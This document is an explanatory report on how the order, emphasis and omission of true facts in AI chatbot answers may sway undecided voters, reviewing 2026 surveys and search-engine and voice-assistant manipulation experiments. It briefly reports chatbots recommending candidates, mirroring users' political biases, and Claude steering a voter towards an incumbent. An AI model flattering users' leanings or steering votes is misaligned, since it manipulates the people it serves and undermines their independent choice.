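# How the Order, Emphasis and Omissions of AI Answers Affect Undecided Voters

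## Three ways an AI answer about an election can favour a candidate

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write a passage one small piece at a time. Most can also search the web before they answer. Some people used them to prepare to vote in the US midterm elections of November 2026.

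An AI answer can favour a candidate even if every statement in it is true, through the order of the statements, the emphasis on some of them, and the omission of others. This is harder to detect than an error, because a fact-checker who goes through the text line by line will find nothing to correct. False answers can also mislead voters. On the eve of the vote, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

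### What voters ask, and how many of them do

The most careful count of people using chatbots for election information comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, conducted between 12 and 18 October 2026. About half of US adults use chatbots for some purpose, but only 8% said they were using them for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Among this group, 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers, according to a local news site's article on the survey (FingerLakes1.com, 2026, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*). Forty percent wanted practical information about registration, polling places or postal voting, and the same share wanted suggestions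 about how to choose whom to vote for. These percentages are based on only 427 respondents, so each has a margin of error of nearly six points. If they are accurate, about 3% of all US adults asked a chatbot for help choosing whom to vote for.

Surveys with looser questions get different results. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) presents an early-May poll by Change Research of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. Fifteen percent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* (2026) describes a Rainey Center poll from the same month, in which 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers political information of every kind.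 In that survey, 44% of 1,000 adults reported some use, although 63% were uncomfortable with a chatbot helping them pick a midterm candidate. Pew's figure deserves the most weight for the midterms because Pew draws its panel at random and asked what people were doing shortly before the vote, whereas Change Research recruited through online adverts and text messages and asked what people expected to do. All of these surveys predate election day, so they miss any questions people asked the night before.

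In the Caucus AI poll, 9% of respondents with no preference between the parties for Congress expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. These undecided respondents were also less likely to seek information through each of the other channels in the poll. The voters whom a slanted answer could most easily sway therefore seem to be the least likely to use a chatbot.

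That finding probably understates how many undecided people read AI answers. People can come across one without opening a chatbot, because Google now places AI-written summaries above many search results. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% of voters said they would use Google Search to learn about candidates. According to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research institute that studies online disinformation, 60% of Americans say they read these summaries.

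A voter can also be loyal to a party and still have no idea whom to choose for a school board. Most of the voters in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), first published in The New York Times, are like this. Two of them, both Californian Democrats, would count as decided in a poll about Congress. Mia Taylor, who describes herself as liberal, photographed a Los Angeles ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Robert Siebelink faced 61 candidates for governor and settled on one in under half an hour.

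### Order, emphasis, omission and framing

*Order* is the sequence in which an answer presents its items. An order effect is a change in judgement caused only by that sequence. It is called primacy when it favours the first item and recency when it favours the last.

*Emphasis* is the space, detail and prominence an answer gives to one consideration or candidate compared with others. Headings, bold type and a place in the opening sentence all add prominence.

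*Omission* means leaving out a candidate or a relevant fact while everything stated remains true.

*Framing* is a broader term that overlaps with emphasis. It means presenting a matter so that one aspect of it guides the reader's judgement, either by dwelling on that aspect or by choosing words that bring it to mind. An answer can present a mayoral race as a contest about transport by spending most of its length on buses, or by describing a parking charge as a tax on drivers. Framing by word choice changes how a single statement reads, while order, emphasis and omission concern the whole answer, including where statements appear, how much space they get and which are left out.

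A fictional race shows the difference. Joan Tarrant and Peter Wicks are the only candidates for mayor of a small town, and a resident who knows neither of them asks an assistant about the election. Six facts are true and equally relevant. A balanced answer might run:

> Joan Tarrant has sat on the town council for eight years. Peter Wicks has run a building firm for eleven. Wicks paid a fine in 2021 for filing his taxes late. Tarrant voted in 2023 to close two library branches. Tarrant would raise parking charges to pay for more buses. Wicks would sell the town's golf course to pay for road repairs.

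Each answer in the table departs from this one in a single respect, and each leans towards Tarrant.

| What changes | What the resident reads |
|---|---|
| Order | The same six sentences, but Tarrant's council service and bus plan come first, then Wicks's fine, his firm and his golf course plan. The library closures come last. |
| Emphasis | The same six sentences in the original sequence, with three more after the bus plan about its routes, its hours and its cost. |
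| Wording | The original answer, except that Wicks "would sell off a public green space to pay for road repairs". |
| Omission | The original answer without the sentence about the libraries. |

These answers would not necessarily help Tarrant. If what comes last influenced readers more than what comes first, the reordered answer would hurt her, because it ends on the library closures. The extra detail about buses might win over a resident without a car and annoy one who parks in the centre every day. A slant is visible in the text, but its effect depends on the reader, and only an experiment can measure it.

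The balanced answer also has a weakness, because it opens with Tarrant. Any prose answer has to put one candidate first, so an assistant can be fair in this respect only across many conversations, for instance by picking the first candidate at random each time.

### Where the categories run together

Suppose the reordered answer were 600 words long and the resident stopped reading after the first screen. A fact-checker would find the library closures in the text, but the resident would vote without knowing about them, just as if the answer had left them out. Emphasis can also gradually become omission, as a candidate's record shrinks from a paragraph to a sentence to nothing. Extra detail makes one side more prominent and also gives the reader more material about it. If seeing more material for one side than for the other changes the reader's judgement, whatever the order, that is an exposure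 effect. An experiment has to hold length constant to separate this from the effect of position.

The definition of omission depends heavily on the word "relevant", because every answer leaves out nearly everything. No short reply could have described all 61 of Siebelink's candidates. Calling a gap an omission requires a view about what the voter should have learned, and people who disagree about politics will often disagree about that too.

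An exchange reported in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) shows how hard the judgement can be. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. When he raised immigration in the Senate race, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's support for stronger border enforcement, funding for the immigration agencies, a named act of Congress and the Trump administration's border policies. It listed no positions for her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. The stated reason was that less detailed material about Anderson's views was publicly available, and that the model had avoided "assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence".

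By the definitions above, this is unequal emphasis and perhaps omission. It is also defensible, since ChatGPT disclosed the gap, and filling it with her party's usual positions would have risked a false statement. Still, Johnson learned a lot about Capito and very little about the other candidate. It is unclear which of them gained. Johnson had told ChatGPT that he was on the left on immigration, so Capito's fuller record may well have counted against her.

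These imbalances can arise without anyone intending them. An assistant that searches the web can only use what it finds, and the political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaigns have noticed, and some now publish more material in formats they believe chatbots favour, such as bullet points. Another cause, according to Anchor Change, is that several large news organisations block AI companies' software from collecting their articles, which limits searches to the sources that remain open. Fewer errors do not solve the problem either. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions, found incomplete and inconsistent answers even as accuracy improved.

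### How an assistant differs from a ranked list

Much of the early evidence on this subject concerns search engines, and it applies only partly to assistants. A search engine decides the order of the links on a results page, but they come from different, named publishers, and a user who distrusts the first can open the fourth.

An assistant selects a few facts from its training or from the pages it has retrieved, condenses them, and joins them into one text with a uniform tone. This can hide disagreements between sources and obscure who first made a claim. Answers often include links, and some users follow them. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter in the same newspaper article, checked several before he filled in his ballot. Users who do not check cannot see what the assistant left out.

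An AI answer also changes with the wording of the question and with what the user has already typed, while a list of links mostly does not. Claude refused to answer Taylor's first question, but after she asked for progressive groups' guides and for strategic options, the conversation ended with advice to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, warned in that article that AI tends to mirror its users' biases, and Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University made a similar point to NPR. Both were giving expert opinions in interviews, not reporting measured effects. If they are right, an undecided voter gives the model less of a leaning to mirror, so what the answer includes depends more on the model's training and on the sources it happens to find.

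In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 queries to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They made the queries by combining 573 questions with 22 variations, such as an opening "I am a Democrat". Every model's answers shifted to some degree when the user stated an identity, with Gemini models the most sensitive, then Claude, then GPT. Answers also changed over the months, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly. Some of the abrupt changes matched updates the companies had announced, and others had no known explanation. The models are now two years old, so the ranking between companies is out of date, but the study still shows that asking a single question on a single day reveals little about what an assistant tells voters.

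Answers also vary by chance, and only the user who asked sees each one. A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random from a set of likely options, so two neighbours who ask the same question a minute apart may get different facts in a different order.

### How experiments isolate an effect

Because so much varies at once, asking people after an election whether they had used an assistant and how they had voted would not show whether the assistant affected their votes. In the Pew survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over, so a difference in voting between users and non-users might reflect only age.

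*Random assignment* solves this by using the equivalent of a coin toss to decide which participant reads which answer. With enough participants, the groups will be much alike in age, party and everything else, including traits nobody measured, so a clear difference in their choices afterwards must come from the answers.

Researchers compare the results with those of a *control group*. If that group reads the balanced answer, the measured difference comes from the one feature the researchers altered, but if it reads nothing, the difference also includes the effect of learning anything at all about Tarrant and Wicks.

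*Counterbalancing* separates the effect of position from the appeal of the candidates. If every participant read about Tarrant first and most chose her, she might have been the more attractive candidate. So researchers give half the participants an answer that opens with Tarrant and the other half the same answer with Wicks first. If each candidate does better when placed first, the difference is due to position.

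Many experiments also make participants undecided by using candidates they do not know. This removes the party labels and earlier impressions that would weaken the effect in a real contest, so the results are likely to overstate what would happen in a well-known race. They may be more accurate for a school board election.

A change in support can be reported in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that 40 of 100 people choose Tarrant before they read a slanted answer and 52 choose her afterwards. Her share has risen by 12 *percentage points*. The *relative change* is the gain divided by the starting number, here 12/40, or 30%. A minor candidate who goes from 10 supporters to 13 has also gained 30%, but only three percentage points. A reader who sees only the 30% needs the starting number to tell the two cases apart.

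## Experiments with biased search rankings

The best-known experiments on slanted information and undecided voters used search results. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that moving pages favourable to one candidate to the top of a results list could raise that candidate's support among undecided voters by 20% or more. They called this the search engine manipulation effect, or SEME.

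Epstein and his co-authors have since found the effect several times. The unit usually used to measure it makes it look about twice as large as it is. Hardly anyone reads thirty web pages, so the effect may come from which pages people read rather than the order they read them in. This possibility matters for AI answers because someone who reads a short answer to the end has seen everything in it.

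### Five experiments in the United States and India

The 2015 paper describes five experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Epstein (2023) reprinted it in *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee. Participants first read short biographies of the candidates, rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked much like Google and listed 30 results, six to a page. The results and the web pages they linked to were real. Afterwards, participants again rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for.

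Everyone in an experiment could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed between groups. In the American experiments, one group's list began with the pages that most favoured one candidate, had neutral pages in the middle and ended with those that most favoured the opponent. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a list that favoured neither candidate.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each. The participants barely knew the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who were rivals in the 2010 Australian election. A fourth experiment used the same candidates online, with 2,100 people from all 50 US states.

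The fifth experiment was much closer to real life, as it ran in India during the 2014 election for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided English-speaking voters who had not yet voted, and randomly gave each a list that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. There was no neutral list. These participants knew the candidates well, rating their familiarity with each at about 8 out of 10, and the effect was much smaller.

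| Experiment | People in the biased groups | Chose the favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

### What "vote manipulation power" measures

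VMP in the table stands for *vote manipulation power*, the measure that Epstein and Robertson introduced. Let *x* be the number of people in the biased groups who chose the candidate their list favoured before searching, and *x′* the number who did so afterwards. Then

VMP = (*x′* − *x*) / *x*

In the US online experiment, 260 more people chose the favoured candidate after the search, a relative increase of 37.1% over the 701 who had chosen that candidate beforehand. As a share of all 1,400 people in the two groups, the gain is 18.6 percentage points.

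Multiplying a VMP by the share of participants who initially supported the favoured candidate gives that candidate's gain in percentage points. If the candidates start tied, a VMP of 39% is a gain of 19.5 points, which makes the result 69.5% to 30.5%. The winning margin is then 39 points, twice the share of participants who changed sides, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper on the order of YouTube videos, points out that VMP equals the winning margin when the initial split is even.

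The measure is harder to interpret with three candidates. In India, the list that favoured Modi increased his supporters from 430 to 462 in a group of 753. The list that favoured Gandhi increased his from 115 to 144 in a group of 709. Each candidate gained about four percentage points, but the relative gain was 7% for Modi and 25% for Gandhi.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argued that VMP exaggerates the effect because it adds together shifts towards opposing candidates, while a real manipulation would favour only one. By her calculation, the Indian lists moved between 2% and 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. She is right about how people have read the number, including Epstein and Robertson, who define VMP as an increase in supporters but later describe it as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. For India, that reading nearly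 triples the effect.

Pooling the groups is still reasonable, because averaging over both directions removes any general drift towards one candidate, which is the purpose of counterbalancing. In the US online experiment, Gillard gained about 6 points even in the control group, which saw the neutral list, perhaps because the pages as a whole made her look better. She gained 24.6 points where the list favoured her, and Abbott gained 12.6 where it favoured him. After adjusting for the drift towards Gillard, the ranking's effect was about 18 points for her and 19 for him.

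Zweig's objections to the two most quoted figures are stronger. She traces the "20% or more" to the Indian experiment, although the American results also exceed 20%. Epstein and Robertson recalculated the Indian VMP without the 56 people who had moved away from the candidate their list favoured, reasoning that a search engine with personalised rankings would not show such people a slanted list. The figure rose from 10.6% to 19.8%. But some people change their minds whatever list they see, so removing only those who moved away from the favoured candidate inflates the result.

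The other figure is 80%, which Epstein has cited as the effect in some demographic groups. It comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, though Zweig mistakenly places it in India. Epstein and Robertson compared many overlapping subgroups, and the largest result from such a comparison is usually too high. Even apart from that problem, the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 62.5% to 97.5%.

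### The 2017 replication

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the US online experiment with the British general election of May 2015 and tested whether warnings would weaken the effect. They collected real search results about David Cameron and Ed Miliband in the month before their experiments.

Four raters scored each page from −5, for one that favoured Cameron, to +5, for one that favoured Miliband. The researchers kept the 15 pages that most strongly favoured each man and arranged these 30 pages in three orders:

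- All 15 pages for Cameron came first, from the most favourable down, followed by the 15 for Miliband.
- The same list ran in reverse, so that Miliband's pages came first.
- Pages for the two men alternated.

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 86% lived in the United States and 11% in India. The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 people to each of three experiments, and within each experiment 400 people saw each order. The steps were the same as in 2015, and participants could not change the search terms.

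One experiment had no warning. In another, participants saw a banner above the results naming the candidate the list favoured. The third used the same banner and labelled each result with the candidate that page favoured. The table covers the 800 people in each experiment whose list favoured one candidate.

| | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away | Net gain in percentage points | VMP |
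|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 182 | 29 | 19.1 | 39.0% |
| Banner | 120 | 32 | 11.0 | 22.1% |
| Banner and labels | 102 | 50 | 6.5 | 13.8% |

Without a warning, the VMP was very close to the 37.1% found in the earlier online experiment. Participants started almost evenly divided, so the net gain of 19.1 points was close to the 19.5 points that the conversion gives for an exact tie.

The banner cut the effect by almost half, and the labels cut it further. Participants who saw labels also spent more time on lower-ranked pages, and their clicks rose at the sixteenth result, where the list switched from one candidate to the other. People who looked further down the list were less swayed by it. Some participants may have resented the slant once they knew of it, since more people moved away from the favoured candidate when every result carried a label.

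Only alternating the search results prevented the effect completely. In the experiment without warnings, 52 of the 400 people who saw the alternating list switched to Miliband and 39 switched to Cameron. In total, 23% changed their vote, compared with 26% of those who saw a one-sided list. Reading about the candidates led a similar share of people to switch in both groups, but with alternating results the switches mostly cancelled out.

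This is good evidence that a balanced list does not push people strongly in one direction, but it does not show that the first place in such a list is harmless. Epstein and colleagues report only one alternating order, not its reverse, so any small advantage of going first would not show up in their data.

### What participants noticed

In their 2015 paper, Epstein and Robertson found that a slanted list could escape notice. In San Diego, they tried to hide the slant with a *mask*, moving one result that favored the opponent up to the first page. With no mask, 75% of people in the biased groups showed no awareness of the slant. When the researchers swapped the fourth result with the twenty-seventh, the figure was 85%. When they swapped the third with the twenty-eighth, nobody showed any awareness, and the list still produced a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 36.7%.

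None of the 68 people were aware of the bias, but 8.6% of participants were in the US online experiment, which used the same mask and a much larger sample. In India, the figure was 0.5%.

All these figures depend on an indirect test. To avoid suggesting bias, the researchers asked only whether anything about the search results had bothered the participants. They counted people as aware if they answered yes and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted" when explaining why. Anyone who noticed the slant but did not mind it, or described it in other words, counted as unaware.

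The 2017 experiments show that this test misses many people who are aware of the bias. Even with a banner, it classified only 21.5% of participants as aware, and adding labels to every result raised that to only 23.4%. Most people had presumably read the banner and seen no reason to complain about it. Epstein and Robertson accept that they probably underestimated detection. Their results support only the weaker claim that few people object to a slanted list unprompted.

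Noticing the slant did not protect people either. In the 2017 experiment without warnings, the VMP was 67.9% among people who showed awareness of the bias and 36.8% among the rest. With warnings, the difference disappeared. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people trust search engines so much that they assume a lopsided list favors the better candidate. That is possible, but the researchers did not assign awareness at random, and people who commented on bias may have differed from the others in many ways.

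### Order or exposure

The experiments by Epstein and colleagues cannot establish that SEME is largely due to order effects, as they claim. An order effect, as defined earlier, requires people to take in the same items in a different order. All participants had access to the same 30 pages, but few can have read them all. In the US online experiment of 2015, they searched for about five minutes on average. In the Cameron-first list of 2017, the first fifteen results all favoured Cameron, so someone who opened only the top five would have read five pages for him and none for Miliband.

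That person has experienced a strong exposure effect, in addition to any effect of the order. Real searchers behave similarly. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million search engine clicks, in which 91.5% were on the first page of results and 32.5% were on the first result alone.

Epstein has some evidence that people's trust in high-ranked results contributes to the effect. In an experiment he describes in his Senate testimony, participants first looked up simple facts in lists where the right answer could appear anywhere. Politically slanted rankings then influenced them less. He concludes that years of finding correct answers at the top have taught people to believe whatever is there. But this exercise might also have led participants to open pages further down the list, and so to read a more balanced set.

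In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), from Delft University of Technology and elsewhere, tried to separate the two explanations. They used lists of only ten results, five on each side, and required participants to spend at least two minutes with them. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

The study crossed five topics with three degrees of ranking bias. The topics were social networking sites, zoos, mobile phone radiation, bottled water and whether obesity is a disease. In the most biased lists, all five results for one side came before all five for the other, while the least biased lists mixed them. Half the lists favoured each side. The analysis covered 364 people, recruited through another online panel, Prolific, who had at most a mild opinion on the topic they saw.

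About 70% of them moved by at least one point on a seven-point scale after searching. The size of the move did not differ significantly between the three degrees of bias (F = 1.67, p = 0.19); chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five. A second test gave a Bayes factor of 8.56 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were about 8.6 times as likely if ranking made no difference as if it did.

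The main test by Draws and colleagues had a serious weakness, which makes their study's apparent contradiction of SEME less clear. They departed from their published plan and analysed the size of each person's change but not its direction, because moves towards opposite sides would otherwise have cancelled out. They could have prevented this by counting each move as towards or away from the side the list favoured, as VMP does.

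If it ignored the direction of vote changes, the test could miss the pattern that Epstein and colleagues had found. In the 2017 experiment without warnings, 26% of people changed their vote after a one-sided list and 23% after an alternating one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the favoured candidates had a net gain of 19 points.

In exploratory analyses outside their plan, Draws and colleagues found that the most biased lists seemed to move people toward the side listed first. Support rose by an average of 0.50 points among people whose list put the supporting side first and fell by 0.17 among those whose list put the opposing side first (p = 0.01).

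Their other exploratory results suggest that exposure was the reason. In the most biased lists, supporting pages made up 74% of the pages people opened when they were listed first, and 32% when they were listed last. Across the whole study, people whose opened pages included a larger share of supporting ones tended to become more supportive (correlation 0.34). Among the 77 people who had opened equal numbers from each side, which side the list favoured made no detectable difference (p = 0.85).

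These findings are tentative. People chose which pages to open, so the correlation does not prove that the pages changed their minds, although their initial opinions did not predict their choices. A group of 77 is also too small to rule out a modest order effect. The whole sample was just large enough to detect a moderate effect, so the study could have missed a small one.

The result also may not carry straight over to elections. The study concerned issues and involved no parties or personalities. More than half of the participants, 209 of 364, saw the question about obesity, and only nine saw the one about zoos. The short list and the two-minute minimum also encouraged people to spread their reading across the results more evenly than they usually do. The share who clicked on a result fell from about 55% for the first to 15% for the sixth, a gentler decline than earlier research had found.

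Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, give a misleading picture of how much independent support SEME has. They wrote that other work had "partially or fully replicated" the effect multiple times, and cited fifteen works. One is the paper by Draws and colleagues, which mainly concluded that ranking had no effect. Eight of the others are by Epstein and various co-authors, including one about people's willingness to disclose personal information.

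A more recent independent test, reported in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024), gave a mixed result. The researchers asked American adults how far they agreed with a statement on a controversial topic, showed them up to ten search results, and asked again. They made the order of the results as one-sided or as balanced as possible, according to an automatic measure of bias. Some lists contained real web pages and others articles written by a language model.

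Among all participants, the order had no significant effect with either kind of list (p = 0.25 for real pages and 0.67 for artificial ones). Among the 118 who clicked on at least one result, a one-sided order shifted opinions towards the favoured side (p = 0.03). For those who opened real pages, the estimated shift was about 0.4 of a point on a scale from −3 to 3.

Ziems and colleagues treat the result for clickers as confirmation of SEME. The result calls for some caution because they narrowed the analysis to clickers after discovering how few people had clicked, and people who click may differ from those who do not. Still, the result fits the exploratory findings of Draws and colleagues. Both studies suggest that a ranking influences people mainly by determining which pages they open, though neither can rule out that people also give some extra weight to whatever comes first.

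If that is right, SEME is better evidence about emphasis and omission in an AI answer than about the order of its sentences. A long, lopsided answer that people stop reading after the first screen resembles the search results used in the 2015 and 2017 experiments. But nearly everyone will read about both candidates in a six-sentence answer, so these experiments give little reason to expect that changing which candidate comes first would have a large effect.

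### How far the results reach

Even as a measure of exposure, the American figures are probably too high for a typical election. Epstein and colleagues call the results of their own replication an "upper-bound" on the influence of rankings. They deliberately chose the most slanted pages they could find, and their participants were unlikely to have strong views about the candidates.

Biased rankings seem to have much less effect on voters who know the candidates well. In the 2015 US online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The Indian voters knew their candidates better still, and their VMP was 10.6%. The Indian experiment also differed from the American ones in other ways, including a third candidate and a live campaign, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the Indian gain of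 about four points is the more sensible starting point for estimating the effect in a well-known national race.

Epstein and Li extended the method from candidates to issues. They recruited 1,137 US residents through Mechanical Turk and admitted only those who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. The three questions were whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Participants again received 30 search results in one of three orders.

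The number of people who chose the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation, or roughly 13, 15 and 10 percentage points. The effect was smallest for sexual orientation, the topic whose arguments participants already knew best. Without a mask, between 29% and 50% of people in the groups shown biased rankings noticed the slant.

These experiments make it less likely that SEME depends on a particular pair of politicians. They do not settle the dispute about order, because the lists were structured as before, with one side's pages filling the top. Epstein and Li collected the data in March 2016, so the findings are older than the publication date suggests.

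The samples are another weakness. Apart from the San Diego and Indian experiments, all of this work by Epstein and his co-authors relied on Mechanical Turk, whose users were younger and more liberal than the American electorate. In the US online experiment of 2015, the participants' average age was 34 and half of them called themselves liberal. Weighting the results to match the US population lowered the VMP only slightly, from 37.1% to between 33.5% and 36.7%. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for the other ways in which people who take paid tasks online may differ from the electorate.

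The setting was also artificial. Participants had one source and were told to use it to decide how to vote. Real voters also hear from friends and see opponents' advertisements and the news, and they can try a different search when the first results look odd. Kadoodle also had no answer boxes, the short replies that Google places above its links.

Perhaps the largest gap in these experiments is that they all measured opinions within minutes of the search, without following up a day or a week later. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that such changes sometimes last only hours. They also speculate that repeated exposure over a campaign would make the changes stronger and more stable, and Epstein and Li suggest for the same reason that single searches may understate the effect. Both outcomes are plausible, but researchers cannot tell which occurs from a single search followed immediately by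 a questionnaire.

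## Experiments with answer boxes, voice assistants and AI summaries

Google introduced its answer boxes, which it calls featured snippets, in 2014. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa speak a single answer without listing other results. Both formats, like the AI summaries that now appear above many search results, let users get a conclusion without opening a page.

A single answer from an answer box, voice assistant or AI summary can change many people's minds. But the best-known experiments gave different groups contradictory claims about the candidates, so they mainly measure how readily people believe an answer. A few other experiments kept the available material the same and changed only which part stood out. They also found clear effects, but none of these experiments was about an election.

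### One answer from a box or a voice

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,736 US participants from Mechanical Turk. As in most of Epstein's search experiments, participants chose between two politicians they barely knew, then chose again after receiving biased information.

In the first experiment, 421 people used a mock search engine whose results favoured either Julia Gillard or Tony Abbott. About half of them also saw an answer box that favoured the same candidate. Vote manipulation power (VMP), the relative increase in people choosing the favoured candidate, was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw a box opened an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't.

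The second experiment tested the box alone by placing it above results that alternated between the candidates. Among the 119 people who saw a biased box, the VMP was 38.6%, equivalent to a gain of about 19 percentage points if the candidates started level. Among the 58 people who saw the same results without a box, Gillard's share rose from 41% to 52%, which is not statistically significant in so small a group. A similar drift toward Gillard could not explain the boxes' effect, because the experiment counterbalanced which candidate the box favored.

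The boxes changed votes without significantly changing how much people liked or trusted one candidate compared with the other. Epstein and colleagues point out that the boxes contained almost no information about the candidates. Participants may have followed a recommendation because they had little other information.

The third experiment replaced the search engine with Dyslexa, a simulation of Alexa. The candidates were Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, rivals in the 2019 Australian election. The 1,138 participants picked one, four or six questions from a list of ten and heard a spoken answer to each. In two of the groups, the second answer favoured the opponent to disguise the bias.

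| Answers heard | VMP | Approximate gain in percentage points | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the favoured candidate | 43.8% | 23 | 4.9% |
| Four for the favoured candidate | 59.5% | 31 | 23.5% |
| Three for, one against | 59.2% | 27 | 5.1% |
| Six for the favoured candidate | 65.8% | 34 | 40.7% |
| Five for, one against | 50.0% | 27 to 29 | 7.1% |

The paper does not list the percentage-point gains, but they can be calculated from its VMPs and significance tests, and they follow a more regular pattern than the VMPs. One opposing answer made no difference to the VMP when there were four answers and a large difference when there were six, but it reduced the percentage-point gain by about 4 points with four answers and by 5 to 7 with six. The VMPs are misleading here because the favoured candidates started with different levels of support.

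In the control groups, support for each candidate changed by between 0% and 7%. With four or six questions, these groups heard equal numbers of answers for each side. With one question, each person in the control group heard an answer biased towards a candidate chosen at random. Overall support in that group did not change because the answers moved people in opposite directions and the switches cancelled out.

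### What the answers claimed

These effects are large, but the answers were openly one-sided. One box opened with "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", another made the same claim for Abbott, and both went on to criticise the opponent.

The spoken answers were less blunt, but they gave the candidates different policies. In one version, Morrison wanted closer relations with the United States, while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other version was identical except that the names were swapped. Americans who believed either version had an obvious reason to prefer one candidate.

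Exchanging the names counterbalances the two versions, but it also means they could not both be true. In the mayoral race described earlier, this would be like telling half the residents that Tarrant would pay for more buses and the other half that Wicks would. That is a different experiment from moving the bus plan to the top of the answer or leaving out the library closures.

The answer bot effect is therefore best understood as a measure of how much people trust a single answer when they know almost nothing else. It is relevant to assistants that make false statements or recommend a candidate, but it provides little evidence about how the order, emphasis or omission of true facts affects voters.

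Participants who noticed the bias sometimes resisted it. In the second experiment, the VMP was 12.5% among people who reported bias and 44.4% among the rest, the opposite of the usual pattern with search results. Among people who heard four one-sided answers, the figures were 21.7% and 75.0%. But noticing the bias did not reliably protect people, since with six one-sided answers the VMP was 63.3% among the 59 who reported bias and 67.4% among the rest.

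### Repeated exposure and several platforms

Voters may receive similar answers many times during a campaign. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested repeated exposure in three experiments with a total of 1,488 participants. They used three successive rounds of biased material on simulations of Google, Alexa and X (formerly Twitter). In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) had 536 people use all three simulations in random order. Of these, 365 saw material that favoured the same candidate each time.

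| Simulated platform | Candidates | VMP after one, two and three exposures | Approximate gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Clinton and Trump | 14.3%, 20.2%, 22.6% | 7, 10, 11 |
| X | Morrison and Shorten | 49.7%, 61.8%, 69.1% | 25, 32, 35 |
| Alexa | Morrison and Shorten | 72.1%, 91.2%, 98.6% | 33, 42, 46 |
| All three, one after another | Morrison and Shorten | 42.4%, 56.5%, 66.7% | 21, 27, 32 |

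The last column again comes from the published VMPs and significance tests. A VMP of 98.6% here means that support for the favoured candidate about doubled, from 46% to 92% of participants, not that nearly everyone changed sides. That is still a very large effect for six short spoken answers, two in each round.

Most of this material also differed in what it claimed about the candidates. In the experiment with several platforms, the simulated X feed contained 29 neutral posts and one news alert accusing a candidate of spending taxpayers' money on a holiday in Mexico. The researchers changed the candidate's name depending on which side they wanted to favour. Only the Google simulation gave everyone the same pages and changed their order.

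Both papers describe the effects of successive exposures as additive, but each exposure added less than the one before. Across the three platforms, the gains were about 21, 7 and 5 points. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because each round leaves fewer people who could still switch to the favoured candidate.

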